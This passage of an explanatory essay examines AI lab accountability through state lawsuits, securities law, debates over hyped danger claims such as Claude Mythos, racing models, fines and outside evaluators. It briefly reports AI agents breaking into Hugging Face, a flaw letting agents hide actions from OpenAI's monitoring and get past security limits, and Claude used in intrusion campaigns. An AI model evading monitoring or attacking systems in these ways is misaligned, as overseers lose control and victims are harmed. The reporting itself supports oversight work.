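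In June 2026 a group of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General announced that 15 states had demanded an explanation from the company after the Hugging Face attack. On 30 September, an official confirmed to Reuters that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs. An investigation can show that a regulator takes a concern seriously, but it isn't evidence that a lab did anything wrong.

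OpenAI gets some of this attention because of its size. The eight states say that ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market, so it would be involved in more of the harm even if every chatbot were equally risky. The number of lawsuits is therefore a poor way to compare labs.

Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial, but it concerned the company's nonprofit mission, not whether ChatGPT's advertising misled customers. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman, who was still chief executive that autumn. The trial is useful to other plaintiffs mainly for its sworn testimony. Tasha McCauley, a former director, described a "toxic culture of lying" at OpenAI. Florida now quotes her, but it still has to prove that specific public statements were misleading.

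### Meta's penalty and settlement

The child-safety cases against Meta show how large these claims can become. A New Mexico jury found 75,000 violations, and at the state's maximum of $5,000 each, the penalty was $375 million. The $567 million nuisance order was in addition to that penalty. Florida's maximum is twice as high, so the same number of violations there would bring a maximum penalty of $750 million. How a court counts violations can therefore matter more than the size of each fine.

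Also in August, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. The deal ended a trial over social media addiction and settled claims by nearly every state. Florida and New Mexico rejected it. Florida's case is going ahead after an appeals court declined to step in (Bolado, 2026, *Fla. Court Says Meta Can't Dodge Child Safety Suit*).

The size of the settlement suggests that Meta saw a serious risk of losing, but none of these cases tested Meta's statements about its AI models. They do show that states can win against a large technology company with the same kinds of claim that OpenAI now faces. Meta also urged its competitors to adopt similar safety measures soon after settling. A company that has to follow costly rules usually wants its rivals to follow them too, and OpenAI already says that policy should cover the whole industry.

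### What changes when a lab sells shares

A claim can break consumer law if it would mislead customers, and securities law if it would mislead investors, who care about many facts that customers don't. Suppose a lab tells investors that its next model is on schedule after internal tests have shown that the model doesn't stay within its limits. Few users would change their plans because of those tests, but an investor might well sell, because a delay could cost the lab billions of dollars.

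US law already bans fraud in private share sales, but a company that offers shares to the public must also file a registration statement describing its business and its risks. If the statement contains an important falsehood or omission, investors can sue the company without proving that it meant to mislead them. Someone who bought shares at $100 and still held them at $70 could claim up to $30 a share, minus any part of the drop that the company can show had another cause.

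Investors suing over later statements, such as a launch announcement or an interview, generally have to prove intent or recklessness, but they don't each have to show that they read the statement. If the shares trade in an efficient market, courts usually presume that investors relied on the price, and that the price reflected what the company had told the public. Investors therefore avoid much of the difficulty Florida may have in finding parents who saw a LinkedIn post.

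A lab can also mislead investors by warning that a problem could happen when it knows the problem already has. For example, it might say its agents "could" escape from a test after they have done so. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue a claim of this kind against Facebook over its warnings about the misuse of users' data.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta have been subject to these rules for years. The rules would give any other lab that lists its shares a strong reason to check its claims about benchmarks and safety before publishing them. They might also make its lawyers wary of frank safety reports, since each admitted weakness could appear in a lawsuit. But leaving out a weakness is also risky if the omission turns an optimistic statement into a half-truth.

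### Allegations, settlements and findings

| Matter | Status | What it has established |
|---|---|---|
| Florida against OpenAI and Altman | Allegation | Only that the case belongs in state court |
| Eight states against OpenAI | Allegation | Nothing yet |
| California against OpenAI | Allegation | Nothing yet in court, though OpenAI has admitted many of the underlying facts |
| Raine and other private suits against OpenAI | Allegation | Nothing yet about whether ChatGPT caused the deaths |
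| FTC inquiry and state subpoenas | Investigation | That regulators want evidence |
| Nearly every state against Meta | Settlement | That Meta will pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures, with no finding about its AI models |
| New Mexico against Meta | Finding | 75,000 violations and a public nuisance, in a case about child safety on social media |
| Fines on lawyers who cited invented cases | Finding | That ChatGPT made up legal cases, and that the lawyers failed to check them |

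## Do labs exaggerate the dangers of their models instead?

Some critics accuse labs of making their models sound more dangerous than they are. When a lab warns that its model can break into banks, it also tells customers and investors how powerful the model is. The warning gives the lab a reason to keep details secret, and it may persuade lawmakers to pass rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Anthropic, which warns about AI more than most of its rivals, gets most of this criticism.

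### Fear as lobbying and as advertising

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means companies bend regulation to their own benefit. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups.

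This could happen even if a law applies equally to every company, because much of the cost of following it is fixed. If audits and paperwork cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on them, while a startup with $20 million spends 50%. But a law can exempt small companies, and California's SB 53 covers only major developers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

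IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* quotes Yann LeCun as saying that people who want regulatory capture are "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to bring about regulation that would eliminate open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. CFA Institute (2026) reports that he wants governments to regulate how people deploy AI and leave research alone.

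Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that a developer who releases a model's weights can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. He is right about that, so greater scrutiny of open models may be justified, but Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that labs with closed models stand to gain from it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, makes only part of this charge. He thinks labs use fear to get attention, but he also wants more regulation. In April 2026, Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes him comparing the marketing to building a bomb and then selling a bomb shelter for $100 million. He granted that some of the safety concerns were real.

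The critics have interests of their own. Venture capitalists invest in startups, Altman competes with Anthropic, and LeCun worked at Meta while it was giving away its Llama models. Neither side's motives can settle the argument, but some of the labs' warnings were specific enough to compare with what happened later.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, but held back the largest version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released bigger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was weak by today's standards, and the harm OpenAI feared did not appear on a noticeable scale.

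In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus sees this as the start of a seven-year routine of "scare, hype, release". He notes that Amodei and Clark helped write OpenAI's announcement before they moved to Anthropic.

But a sincere lab could easily have done the same: warned people, held the model back, watched what happened with the smaller versions, and released the full one if nothing went wrong. To tell sincerity from marketing, we would need to know what OpenAI was looking for during those nine months and what result would have made it withhold the full model. OpenAI had no commercial products in 2019, so it wasn't trying to win customers, but it did need investors.

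### The AI-run espionage campaign

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. The hackers chose the targets and told Claude it was testing defences for a security company. Claude then explored the networks, wrote code to exploit flaws, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. A handful of the break-ins succeeded.

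The 80–90% figure depends on what counts as work. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said people built the software that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part. For example, if the attacks took 100 hours of work, of which Claude did 85, and people had already spent 100 hours building the software, Claude's share of the total would be about 43%.

Klein also said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that Claude waited for a person to review its findings before it tested a target's defences. He estimated that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without Claude. His account describes a big saving in labour, but it doesn't fit well with Anthropic's headline claim of a large-scale attack "executed without substantial human intervention".

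The announcement also overstated the attack's speed by a factor of hundreds. It originally said that Claude made thousands of requests per second, an error that Anthropic corrected the next day to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". Still, Anthropic marked the correction openly, and it also reported that Claude had invented credentials and presented public information as secret, which it would have left out if the announcement were purely an advertisement.

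Security researchers mostly complained that they couldn't check the story. Reports of this kind usually list indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the attackers' web addresses or the digital fingerprints of their files. Anthropic published none. University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that without them, other organisations couldn't tell whether the same group had attacked them. Klein said that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with companies and research labs, which helps some defenders but not the public.

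Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wanted to know which tasks AI had really sped up. Dan Tentler, a security specialist, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could (*Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*, 2025).

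Anthropic had overstated what its models could do before. In 2024 its security chief said one of them could spot complex vulnerabilities with "trivial prompting". He backed down after a researcher pointed out that the model seemed to have made up a flaw and its fix, according to The Stack.

Later evidence supports the general warning. In February 2026 the security company Gambit reported finding logs of a hacker using Claude to break into Mexican government systems. TechRadar reports that a single attacker hit nine agencies and that, by Gambit's estimate, AI accounted for about 75% of the commands run on the victims' machines. Gambit had a reason to want attention, because it published the research on the day it announced $61 million in funding, as Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) notes. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported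 finding criminals with an attack on a previously unknown flaw. It believes they used AI to develop the attack, and this was the first such case it had found.

So Anthropic was right that hackers would hand much of their work to AI, but it is still the public's only source for the details of the campaign it described. MITRE's catalogue of hacking campaigns includes this one, but the entry follows Anthropic's description so closely that it adds no independent confirmation.

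### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, claimed that it was a "leap" in finding and exploiting software flaws, and declined to release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it instead gave selected organisations access to the model, with up to $100 million in free use, so that they could fix their software.

Schneier said in *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”* that many smaller models were just as capable as Mythos. Marcus objected in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that Anthropic had tested the model with some normal protections switched off, and that the model was only incrementally better than its predecessors. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport compared Mythos's 83.1% on a cybersecurity benchmark with 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and called the gain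 "solid incremental progress". But the same scores mean that the failure rate roughly halved, from 33.4% to 16.9%, so they can support either side.

This time outsiders could check, because the UK's AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos. The institute has run the same kinds of test since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with older models on equal terms, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood explains. Mythos solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

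The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports a test in which Mythos had to carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no model had finished it before. Its lead over Opus 4.6 on this measure could be luck. If the two models were equally good and three of their 20 combined attempts succeeded, all three successes would be Mythos's about one time in ten. Mythos completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16, which is better evidence that Mythos is more capable.

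In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished the same attack in six of ten attempts. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the new version also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

The simulated networks had no defenders, and the tests didn't penalize the model for setting off alarms, so the institute can't say whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system. That leaves little support for the most extreme fears. Marcus describes one from *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman, who worried that children might accidentally blow up the power grid. But Friedman wrote that, and Anthropic shouldn't be blamed for every frightening article about its model.

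Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reaches different conclusions about the model's ability to find flaws and its ability to exploit them. On benchmarks that mostly measure exploitation, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend (plausibly three to thirteen), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had concluded that the two models were equal from results for an early version of Mythos.

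The evidence that Mythos was much better at finding flaws is weaker. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 262% above their 2025 baseline, but Project Glasswing had also paid for an enormous amount of searching. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used piece of software that other AI tools had already checked, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos found more than those tools had.

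Anthropic was therefore right about half of the "leap" it claimed, but hasn't proved the other half. Altman's complaint also looks weaker now, because five months later OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities to a small group.

In June, Anthropic released a newer Mythos model. Marcus took this as proof that the original alarm was a publicity stunt, since no disaster had happened and Anthropic now treated the product as safe to sell. The lack of a disaster is weak evidence, because Anthropic had limited who could use Mythos while its partners fixed their software. His point about the release is stronger, because Epoch AI describes the newer model as modestly better at hacking, so Anthropic's case for selling it had to rely on the safeguards it had added.

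### Overstating both power and safety

A lab can exaggerate both how much damage its model could do and how well it controls the model. Together, the two claims help sell the model, because customers want a powerful model and governments want a careful company in charge of it. Altman parodied this message as the claim that AI needs to be under the control of "just us, because we're the trustworthy people".

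The two exaggerations can also hide each other. Suppose a lab says that its model could carry out 80% of the attacks hackers ask for, and that its safeguards block 95% of those requests. About four in 100 attempts would succeed (0.8 × 0.05). If the true figures are 40% and 90%, the result is also four in 100 (0.4 × 0.1). The number of successful attacks would match the lab's prediction, even though the lab had claimed that its model was twice as capable as it was and that its safeguards failed half as often as they did.

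An outside tester could find out whether a lab exaggerates its model's dangers by running the model with its safeguards switched off, then switching them back on and trying to get past them. Counting attacks could not show this. Critics who think the lab is hiding a danger and critics who think it is inventing one should both want these tests, because the results would address both concerns.

### How to recognise a sincere warning

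A warning is weak evidence of sincerity if the lab carries on as before. Anthropic gave up two months of general sales of its best model, but that is only moderate evidence, because its valuation jumped after the announcement, according to Marcus, and the organisations in Project Glasswing are also potential customers. The costly training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic later in 2026 are harder to explain as marketing.

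A lab's sacrifices can show that it believes its warning, but the warning may still be wrong. LeCun called the "Mythos drama" a product of "self-delusion", according to Telecomlive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*. This differs from his accusation in November, because people who have deluded themselves aren't trying to trick anyone. They would make sacrifices as readily as people whose fears are justified, so only tests can show that the warning is true.

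The amount of detail a lab publishes also helps show whether it is exaggerating. Anthropic did much better with Mythos, which it let the institute test, than with the espionage campaign. A lab may have to withhold details of a flaw while hackers could still use it, but it can publish them once the software is fixed.

Lobbying may be the best test of the capture theory, which predicts that labs will push for rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves. Sacks says they already do. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* quotes him saying the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open source competition". In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi relays the reply that one proposed bill in practice doesn't restrict open models and imposes expensive requirements on the closed labs, though thezvi hadn't yet read the bill.

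Sacks and LeCun mostly infer the labs' motives from who would benefit. The amendments that labs privately request from lawmakers would be better evidence. If Anthropic publicly called a danger catastrophic and then asked to be exempt from tests for it, its warning would look like marketing. A request for strict tests of its own models, even when its competitors escaped them, would be hard to explain as an attempt at regulatory capture.

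## Can labs be left to regulate themselves?

Self-regulation means that companies write, apply and police their own rules. The argument against leaving AI labs to regulate themselves has four steps:

1. Customers can't see how safe a model is, so a safety promise attracts them whether or not the lab keeps it.
2. A lab that delays a launch to keep its promise loses business to rivals.
3. Nobody outside the lab can reliably check what it did or make it pay for breaking its word.
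4. So labs will break their promises when keeping them would cost the most.

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof described the underlying problem using the example of used cars. If buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one, they pay the same for both, and sellers of good cars can't recover the cost of quality. A lab that spends an extra $100 million on safety tests is in a similar position if customers can't tell it from a lab that doesn't. Akerlof's argument suggests that an inspection could solve the problem if buyers trusted it and careless sellers would fail it.

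Labs do sometimes regulate themselves. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests went badly, although no outsider could have forced it to. But without an outside check, whether a lab keeps its promises depends on its leaders, and customers have little way of knowing which leaders mean what they say.

A lab can also change a promise before it is due. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the promise was no longer in the policy by May 2025, when Anthropic released its first model under level three. Anthropic called the 2023 version "outdated" and said its current policy did set capability thresholds for level four.

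Former OpenAI directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley wrote in The Economist in 2024 that AI companies can't be trusted to govern themselves and need outside regulation, as Business Insider reported. Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023) had drawn a similar lesson in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation*, days after Sam Altman returned to the company. OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive, which is about as strong as an internal check gets, but when it dismissed Altman, he was back within days.

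That is only one case, and the facts are disputed. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, rejected Toner and McCauley's account of events. Even if Toner and McCauley are right, one board losing a fight with staff and investors doesn't show that every internal check must fail.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled the claim about rivals mathematically. In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

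A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows anyone's ability, every team has chosen the same s, and one team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the cut gains it εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway 1/n of the time, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

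s = μ / (en)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know every team's ability. The table uses their formulas with μ = 1, so dropping all precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible lead in ability.

| What teams know about ability | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
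|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own only | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In these examples, having more rivals, more enmity or some knowledge of ability makes disaster more likely. The direction of these changes is more useful than the probabilities themselves, which aren't forecasts because nobody has measured μ or e.

In the model, the knowledge that seems to count against transparency is about who is ahead, which is roughly what benchmark scores provide. Teams in the model cannot inspect each other's precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to be more careful than the race would otherwise allow, but such an agreement would require that kind of inspection.

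The paper's model has no regulator, but one is easy to add. Suppose a team that drops all precautions expects to pay a fine of F, and a team that drops some of them expects to pay proportionately less. The loss from cutting safety by ε is now ε/n + εF, so the safety level becomes s = (μ/e)(1/n + F). With five teams and μ = e = 1, safety is 0.2 without a fine and 0.5 if F is 0.3. Since F is a fraction of the value of winning, raising safety that far requires the expected fine for dropping all precautions to be 30% of the prize.

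The model assumes one race with one winner, whereas real labs launch AI systems every few months and can recover from losing a round. Companies that compete repeatedly also find it easier to cooperate, since each can retaliate in the next round if another cheats. On the other hand, the model assumes that only the winning team can cause a disaster, but the AI system that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal one that OpenAI never planned to sell.

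### When does cutting a corner pay?

A company that cares only about money will cut a corner when

G > p × F

where G is what it gains, p is the chance that a regulator catches and fines it, and F is the fine.

A lab with an annual revenue run rate of $40 billion takes in about $770 million a week. If skipping a required safety test let it launch earlier and gain 1% of one week's revenue, it would bring in an extra $7.7 million. The 1% is an illustrative assumption, and counting revenue instead of profit overstates the gain.

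California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Law | Maximum fine for this lab | Chance of a fine needed to deter it |
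|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | Even a certain fine leaves it $6.7 million ahead |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | Even a certain fine leaves it $6.7 million ahead |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | Even a certain fine leaves it $4.7 million ahead |
| EU AI Act | $1.2 billion | About 0.64%, or 1 in 156 |

A lab of this size earns $1 million, the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53, in about 13 minutes. For fines alone to deter it, California would have to prove at least eight separate violations, or at least 16 if the lab thought it had an even chance of escaping punishment.

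The European fine is a weaker deterrent than it looks. The Commission bases it on the previous financial year, when a fast-growing lab may have had half the turnover, and that doubles the chance of a fine needed to deter the lab to 1.3%. Regulators also rarely impose the maximum. If the lab expects a fine of $120 million, a tenth of the $1.2 billion maximum, the chance has to be 6.4%. If skipping the test also gains the lab 10% of a week's revenue instead of 1%, the chance has to be 64%.

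The formula also leaves out lawsuits, lost customers and bad publicity, which could easily cost a lab more than $1 million. OpenAI would have had good reason to contest the accusation that it broke SB 53 even if the fine had been zero. So the state laws probably work mostly by making labs disclose information and by making it a legal matter when a lab violates its safety plan. Because the laws rely on disclosure, their weakest point may be what they require labs to report.

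SB 53 gives a lab 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California, and the RAISE Act allows 72 hours. But under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, if this happens outside a test of such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Agents that break into another company without hurting anybody could fall outside both definitions, so a lab could argue that it had no duty to report an incident as serious as the Hugging Face attack.

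The Commission has stronger tools than fines. It can demand documents and access to a model, and order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026, so there is little record of how it uses them. The Act applies to models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a lab uses only inside its own offices in San Francisco.

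### Lessons from chemicals and nuclear power

Other dangerous industries have tried to regulate themselves, with mixed results. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the American chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety. The programme had no independent inspections or real penalties in its early years.

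King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used public records of toxic emissions to compare members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies. They found that dirtier companies were more likely to join, and that members improved no faster than non-members, and possibly more slowly. A poor performer could therefore benefit from the programme's reputation without improving.

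The American nuclear industry did better. Operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other operators, regularly inspect and rate every plant. The institute shows chief executives how their companies' ratings compare with those of their peers, and a bad rating can raise a plant's insurance costs.

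The institute also had the backing of a government regulator, and sometimes needed it. For years the institute criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but too little changed. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. The institute's criticism helped push out the company's top executives only after the shutdown.

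Self-regulation worked in nuclear power because there were inspections, consequences and a regulator with the power to close a plant. Operators also had a strong common interest in safety, since another meltdown anywhere in the country could have put them all out of business. AI labs share such an interest to some extent, because there are few of them, as in nuclear power, and OpenAI's agents brought unwelcome attention to the whole industry.

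Neither comparison fits perfectly. King and Lenox could measure results because chemical plants had to report their emissions to the government, and nobody collects comparable figures on AI safety. They also studied routine pollution, and a programme that fails to reduce it might still prevent some explosions.

The nuclear comparison fails partly because AI labs compete with each other. Most American electricity companies in 1979 had a local monopoly, and regulators let them pass many safety costs on to customers. A plant manager could teach a neighbouring utility how to avoid an accident without losing business. A lab that explains its safeguards to a competitor may also reveal how its models work. Reactors also changed more slowly than AI models do, so an inspector's knowledge stayed useful for decades. The institute keeps its plant evaluations confidential, which may encourage candour,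 but confidential evaluations of AI labs would not help customers find out whether a lab is telling the truth.

David Robinson wants labs to run like nuclear plants. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he puts more weight on culture than on "specific rules or new laws". Thezvi agrees that determined people will get around rules, and thinks Anthropic has tried harder than its rivals to build a safety culture, though still not hard enough. But a company's culture is even harder for outsiders to see than its test results, and regular inspection is one of the few ways to check it.

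### What the White House Accord adds

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of all five frontier labs and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The one-page text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, describes four layers of control:

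1. Monitor models during training and deployment, and make sure they don't hack into systems.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that the monitoring works and to get problems fixed.
3. Have an independent outsider assess the same controls.
4. Have an independent committee of the board oversee all of this and receive the reports.

These measures are sensible and fit what went wrong in July. OpenAI could monitor its models' reasoning but wasn't doing so on most research runs, the kind of gap the second and third layers should expose. However, the reports go to the board, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish anything.

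Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump called the accord "morally binding". In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies explains that the committee's agreements must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. By that standard, the accord's phrase "we believe each company should implement" is useless, because nobody can prove that a company has broken it.

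That criticism leaves out a firmer sentence near the end, in which the signatories state that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A company that appointed no outside evaluator would clearly break that commitment, but it would be much harder to show that a company had appointed a weak one. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text neither creates a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. The companies will meet regularly to set those standards themselves.

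The federal government has chosen voluntary arrangements more than once. In June Trump ordered a voluntary framework under which the government can examine frontier models before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes the order as continuing the approach of the Biden commitments of 2023, with more emphasis on cybersecurity and national security. The AI Responsibility Accord allows, though, that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law later. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which means by about the start of February 2027.

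The accord has already had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when OpenAI announced new outside assessors in November, it linked them to its commitments under the accord. A better test will be whether Meta and xAI, whose safety documents have been the thinnest, allow any outside assessors in.

### Evaluators inside the labs

An embedded evaluator works inside a lab for weeks or months instead of testing a finished model from outside. Dario Amodei promised in September that Anthropic would host some and give them access like an employee's, and Altman promised to match him. The agreements that followed differ a great deal.

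| | METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Six people | Two people for three weeks | Six people for four months |
| What they publish | Their own assessments, which Anthropic can't veto | A broad summary of a 61-page private report | Two reports |
| Redactions | Narrow categories only, and METR can dispute them publicly | OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had | OpenAI can request them, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain their effect |
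| Access to staff | Anthropic encourages its staff to treat METR like colleagues | Some technical staff | Authorised staff whom OpenAI selects |

Anthropic's terms are the best of the three. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR's team has company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is on the lowest of three tiers and needs permission to publish.

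UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared METR to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. A bigger difference is that METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and can only publish what it finds, while a bank has no legal right to send its examiners away and their agency can order it to change.

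Publication can still be very useful. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers in OpenAI's summer pilot found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring. They also found a way for coding agents to get past security limits. According to METR, a single METR employee found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in March, also in three weeks. Outsiders can evidently find problems that capable internal teams have missed.

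OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this when they published. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings, according to The Wall Street Journal. Some redaction was reasonable for security, but readers of the summary can't tell how much of the other 61 pages concerned security and how much was merely embarrassing.

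OpenAI's November agreements improve on this in places. Apollo will look for signs that models work against their developer. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something an employee told it. It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that Apollo can suggest whom to talk to, but OpenAI decides. That seriously limits Apollo's ability to find out whether managers ignored a warning.

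The other three assessors have narrower jobs. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run, a smaller task than it had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to study OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Thezvi welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of Altman's pledge. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which matters most in deciding whether to trust self-regulation. The three safety researchers OpenAI fired also see the terms as a retreat. Mikita Balesni recalls asking colleagues, while outside auditors haggled over small improvements in access, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

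### Who chooses and pays the inspector?

A lab that chooses its own evaluator can pick a lenient one and decline to invite a strict one back, so even an honest evaluator has a reason to be lenient. Financial ties strengthen that incentive. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is one of Anthropic's evaluators. Anthropic will pay Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that nobody should evaluate a lab while having other significant business with it.

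METR depends less on the labs for money. It reports raising about $71 million in funding commitments in six months, but it still needs the labs' permission for access. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all agreed to take part. That shows one evaluator can assess several labs using the same questions. xAI did not take part and was not obliged to.

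The labs have reason to worry about secrecy. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents this year, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator with access to several labs' secrets would be an attractive target and would need correspondingly strong security.

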